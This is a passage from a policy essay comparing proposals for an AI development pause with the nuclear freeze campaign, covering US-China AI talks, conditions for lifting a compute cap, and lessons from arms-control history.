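Some specialists thought asking for a pause was the wrong way to begin. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, told CBS that a coordinated slowdown "might not be the right frame" for engaging China. She suggested sharing good practice in cybersecurity, cooperating against terrorist misuse and opening low-level technical talks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed that each country reduce the risks in its own interest, whatever the other did. His approach needs no treaty, but it gives neither country any assurance that the other is doing the same.

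Amodei supported a pause in principle but ranked it last in feasibility. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, he set out four levels of agreement with governments such as China's. They can be compared with what the two countries had announced by late November 2026:

| Amodei's levels, easiest first | What Washington and Beijing had announced |
|---|---|
| Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | No such ban; an oral understanding about military decisions |
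| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | A plan to exchange testing practices |
| Set a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves | Nothing |
| Limit the overall rate of development, or pause it | Nothing |

The dialogue began as part of trade talks. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, and that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls. Five days later, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the Chinese version of the announcement, which had nearly the same terms but called the technology AI.

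By mid-November the two governments had added little detail. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

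Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's Xinhua news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should keep AI "under human control," according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments scheduled their next AI session for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

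In two months, the governments had created a forum, promised a hotline and reached an unwritten understanding. This supports Ng's view that smaller steps are easier to agree on, but none of these steps would have slowed AI development or required a company to test anything. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to Amodei's second level.

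Amodei ranked the proposals by political difficulty, and ranking them by how hard they are to verify would give a different order. Governments could easily sign a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, but they signed a ban on the weapons themselves in 1972, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. A speed limit on self-improving systems would require inspectors to follow research inside the laboratories, which is probably harder than checking that large training runs have stopped. Amodei defended the speed limit by comparing it to treaties that capped missile numbers while "preserving each country's deterrent." The comparison is weak because nobody knows whether a country with slightly weaker AI could deter one with a decisive lead.

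Supporters of a broad demand can reply that it produces pressure for smaller agreements. They have some evidence in the timing, since Bessent made his proposal eight days after Amodei published his essay on September 12. But Beijing had already said after a summit in May that the two governments would hold talks on AI, so the pressure may only have sped up the talks, as the freeze campaign may have sped up the opening of START.

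Domestic policy offers somewhat better evidence. Two weeks after Trump dismissed the warnings, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reported that the companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. Public alarm probably helped, and so did that summer's hacking incidents involving AI agents. The accord also let Trump respond without slowing AI development, much as Reagan had answered the freeze movement with missile defense.

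The fear of distraction was stronger in 1982 in one respect, because SALT II was a finished treaty that the freeze campaign might have displaced. No comparable AI agreement was awaiting ratification in 2026. But the fear was stronger in 2026 in another respect, because Beijing was suspicious of the idea of slowing down, while Moscow had formally endorsed a comprehensive freeze in 1983. An American campaign for a pause might therefore help at home, even if American negotiators would be unwise to open talks by proposing one.

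### What would end a pause

A nuclear freeze was supposed to lead to reductions, so its supporters did not have to explain when the two countries could safely resume building weapons. Most supporters of an AI pause, by contrast, expect development to resume. In a June 2026 commentary, *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention*, Hahn asked "a pause toward what, exactly?" He wanted to know how much progress researchers would have to make in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, and how well they would have to understand what happens inside a model before a pause could end. He noted that Anthropic had acknowledged a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but had not specified any of these.

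Hahn overstated Anthropic's position, since Favaro and Clark had asked more for the option of a pause than for an immediate one. But his complaint is still fair, because without an agreed test of whether the danger has been solved, the side that wants to resume and the side that benefits from the pause can always give whichever answer suits them.

Finke's paper tried to supply the missing part. Finke assumed that China and the NATO countries had agreed to cap the computation used to train any AI system, and asked what should allow them to raise the cap. Finke looked at earlier agreements, including START, the 1972 treaty on missile defenses and the Paris climate agreement. None defined an achievement that would end the agreement. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave.

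Finke then graded possible conditions. In the table, "accuracy" means the condition is met only when the danger has fallen, and "verifiability" means every party can tell whether it has been met.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers prepare for the date |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Safety under a cap is weak evidence of safety without one |
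| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Governments may disagree with experts about how much is enough |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | A country whose participation is required could block it |
| Withdrawal after "extraordinary events" | Low | Low | Parties dispute whether a withdrawal is legitimate |

The most accurate condition for lifting a pause is hard to write because researchers do not agree on what would make advanced AI safe. One company's testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system produce harmful output in all ten test cases, and none succeeded. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have lifted the pause too early.

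Finke therefore recommended deciding later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model was the 1985 Vienna Convention, under which countries committed to studying the ozone layer before they agreed on what to restrict. Finke reversed the order, putting the restrictions first.

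This answers Hahn's question about who decides but postpones his question about what they should require. It also lets a government that wants to resume do so easily, by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing an extension. Critics had found the same flaw in the House freeze resolution of 1983. Finke suggested that a chosen group of countries could decide instead, but this would not help if the United States or China wanted to leave.

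Richard Garwin warned that both sides would prepare for the end of a fixed-term freeze. His warning applies even more strongly to an AI pause, since everyone would expect AI companies to start again. Finke conceded that the companies could use the time before the pause expired to get ready. Five years is also a long time to keep a fixed cap on computation, because at the rate of efficiency gains assumed earlier, a run that took 100,000 chips at the start would take only about 3,000 by the end.

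Any party could also withdraw on four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a large AI data center had taken about four months, so the parties would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would have left the clause out. The United States used a similar clause to leave the missile defense treaty in 2002, over Russian objections, so Beijing would have reason to wonder whether it would use this one too.

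### Two arguments from nuclear history

In September 2026 The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, an extract from a book on the AI industry, urged campaigners to copy the nuclear freeze. It credited Forsberg with choosing a demand ordinary people could understand, and described how her idea spread from three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts to about a third of the American electorate. The campaign never won a freeze, but in this account it changed the political climate so much that Reagan and Gorbachev came close to abolishing nuclear weapons in 1986. The writer thought AI policy had a similar "priesthood" of experts, who preferred technical proposals and inside influence to a mass movement.

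This directly answers the distraction objection, and the history partly supports it, but it gives the movement more credit for the later reductions than the evidence justifies. The historical account also neglects the experts' other objections. It treats fears of Soviet superiority as unfounded and does not discuss the SS-20 missile, where the Soviet advantage was real. It does not explain how inspectors would have checked warhead plants or what Forsberg's terms would have allowed factories to make.

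Those omissions matter more for AI. Forsberg could say that her freeze preserved rough parity, but a pause in 2026 would begin with one country ahead. Failing to win a pause may also be harder to undo than failing to win a freeze. The superpowers could dismantle the warheads they had built despite the freeze campaign, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after others have copied it.

The Nation reported that Randy Kehler, who had put the first freeze proposition on the ballot, regretted allying the campaign with politicians who joined mainly to oppose Reagan. Supporters of an AI pause risked making the same mistake. The most prominent in Congress included Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for lawmakers to pause advanced AI "with urgency," while Trump and the Republican House speaker opposed slowing down.

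Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* drew the opposite lesson from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It was partly a reply to the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who wanted an equivalent treaty for AI. The Free Beacon noted that five countries had nuclear weapons when the treaty was ratified and that four more had acquired them since. It credited restraint mostly to American power, because allies who trusted the United States to defend them had less need for their own bombs.

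The point about alliances is good, but the count is misleading. As Finke noted, India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and Israel probably had a working weapon before the treaty existed. North Korea is the only country that joined, left and built a bomb. A fair assessment would also consider how many countries would have nuclear weapons without the treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

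The treaty is also a poor model for a pause between two leading powers. It was designed to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept enlarging their arsenals under it. Its record is more relevant to the countries outside an AI agreement, which Finke also worried about.

The Free Beacon's case against a pause most resembles the 1980s fear that Americans would keep an agreement while others cheated. It argued that no sensible leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools in the hope that somebody else would punish an attacker. It also said a pause would come too late, because Chinese hackers had already attacked Taiwanese government websites using a program built on an "open-weight" model, which anyone can download. That attack shows that a pause could not remove the tools people already had. Nor would the nuclear freeze have removed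 existing weapons, since it was aimed mainly at future ones.

The Free Beacon ended by rejecting "unilateral disarmament." This is a fair criticism of Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill, which would have stopped the construction of new AI computing capacity in the United States without requiring China to stop. Forsberg had insisted on a bilateral nuclear freeze to avoid that charge. To argue against a pause that bound both countries, the Free Beacon would have needed to show that China could cheat undetected or would gain more from stopping than the United States would, but it examined neither question.
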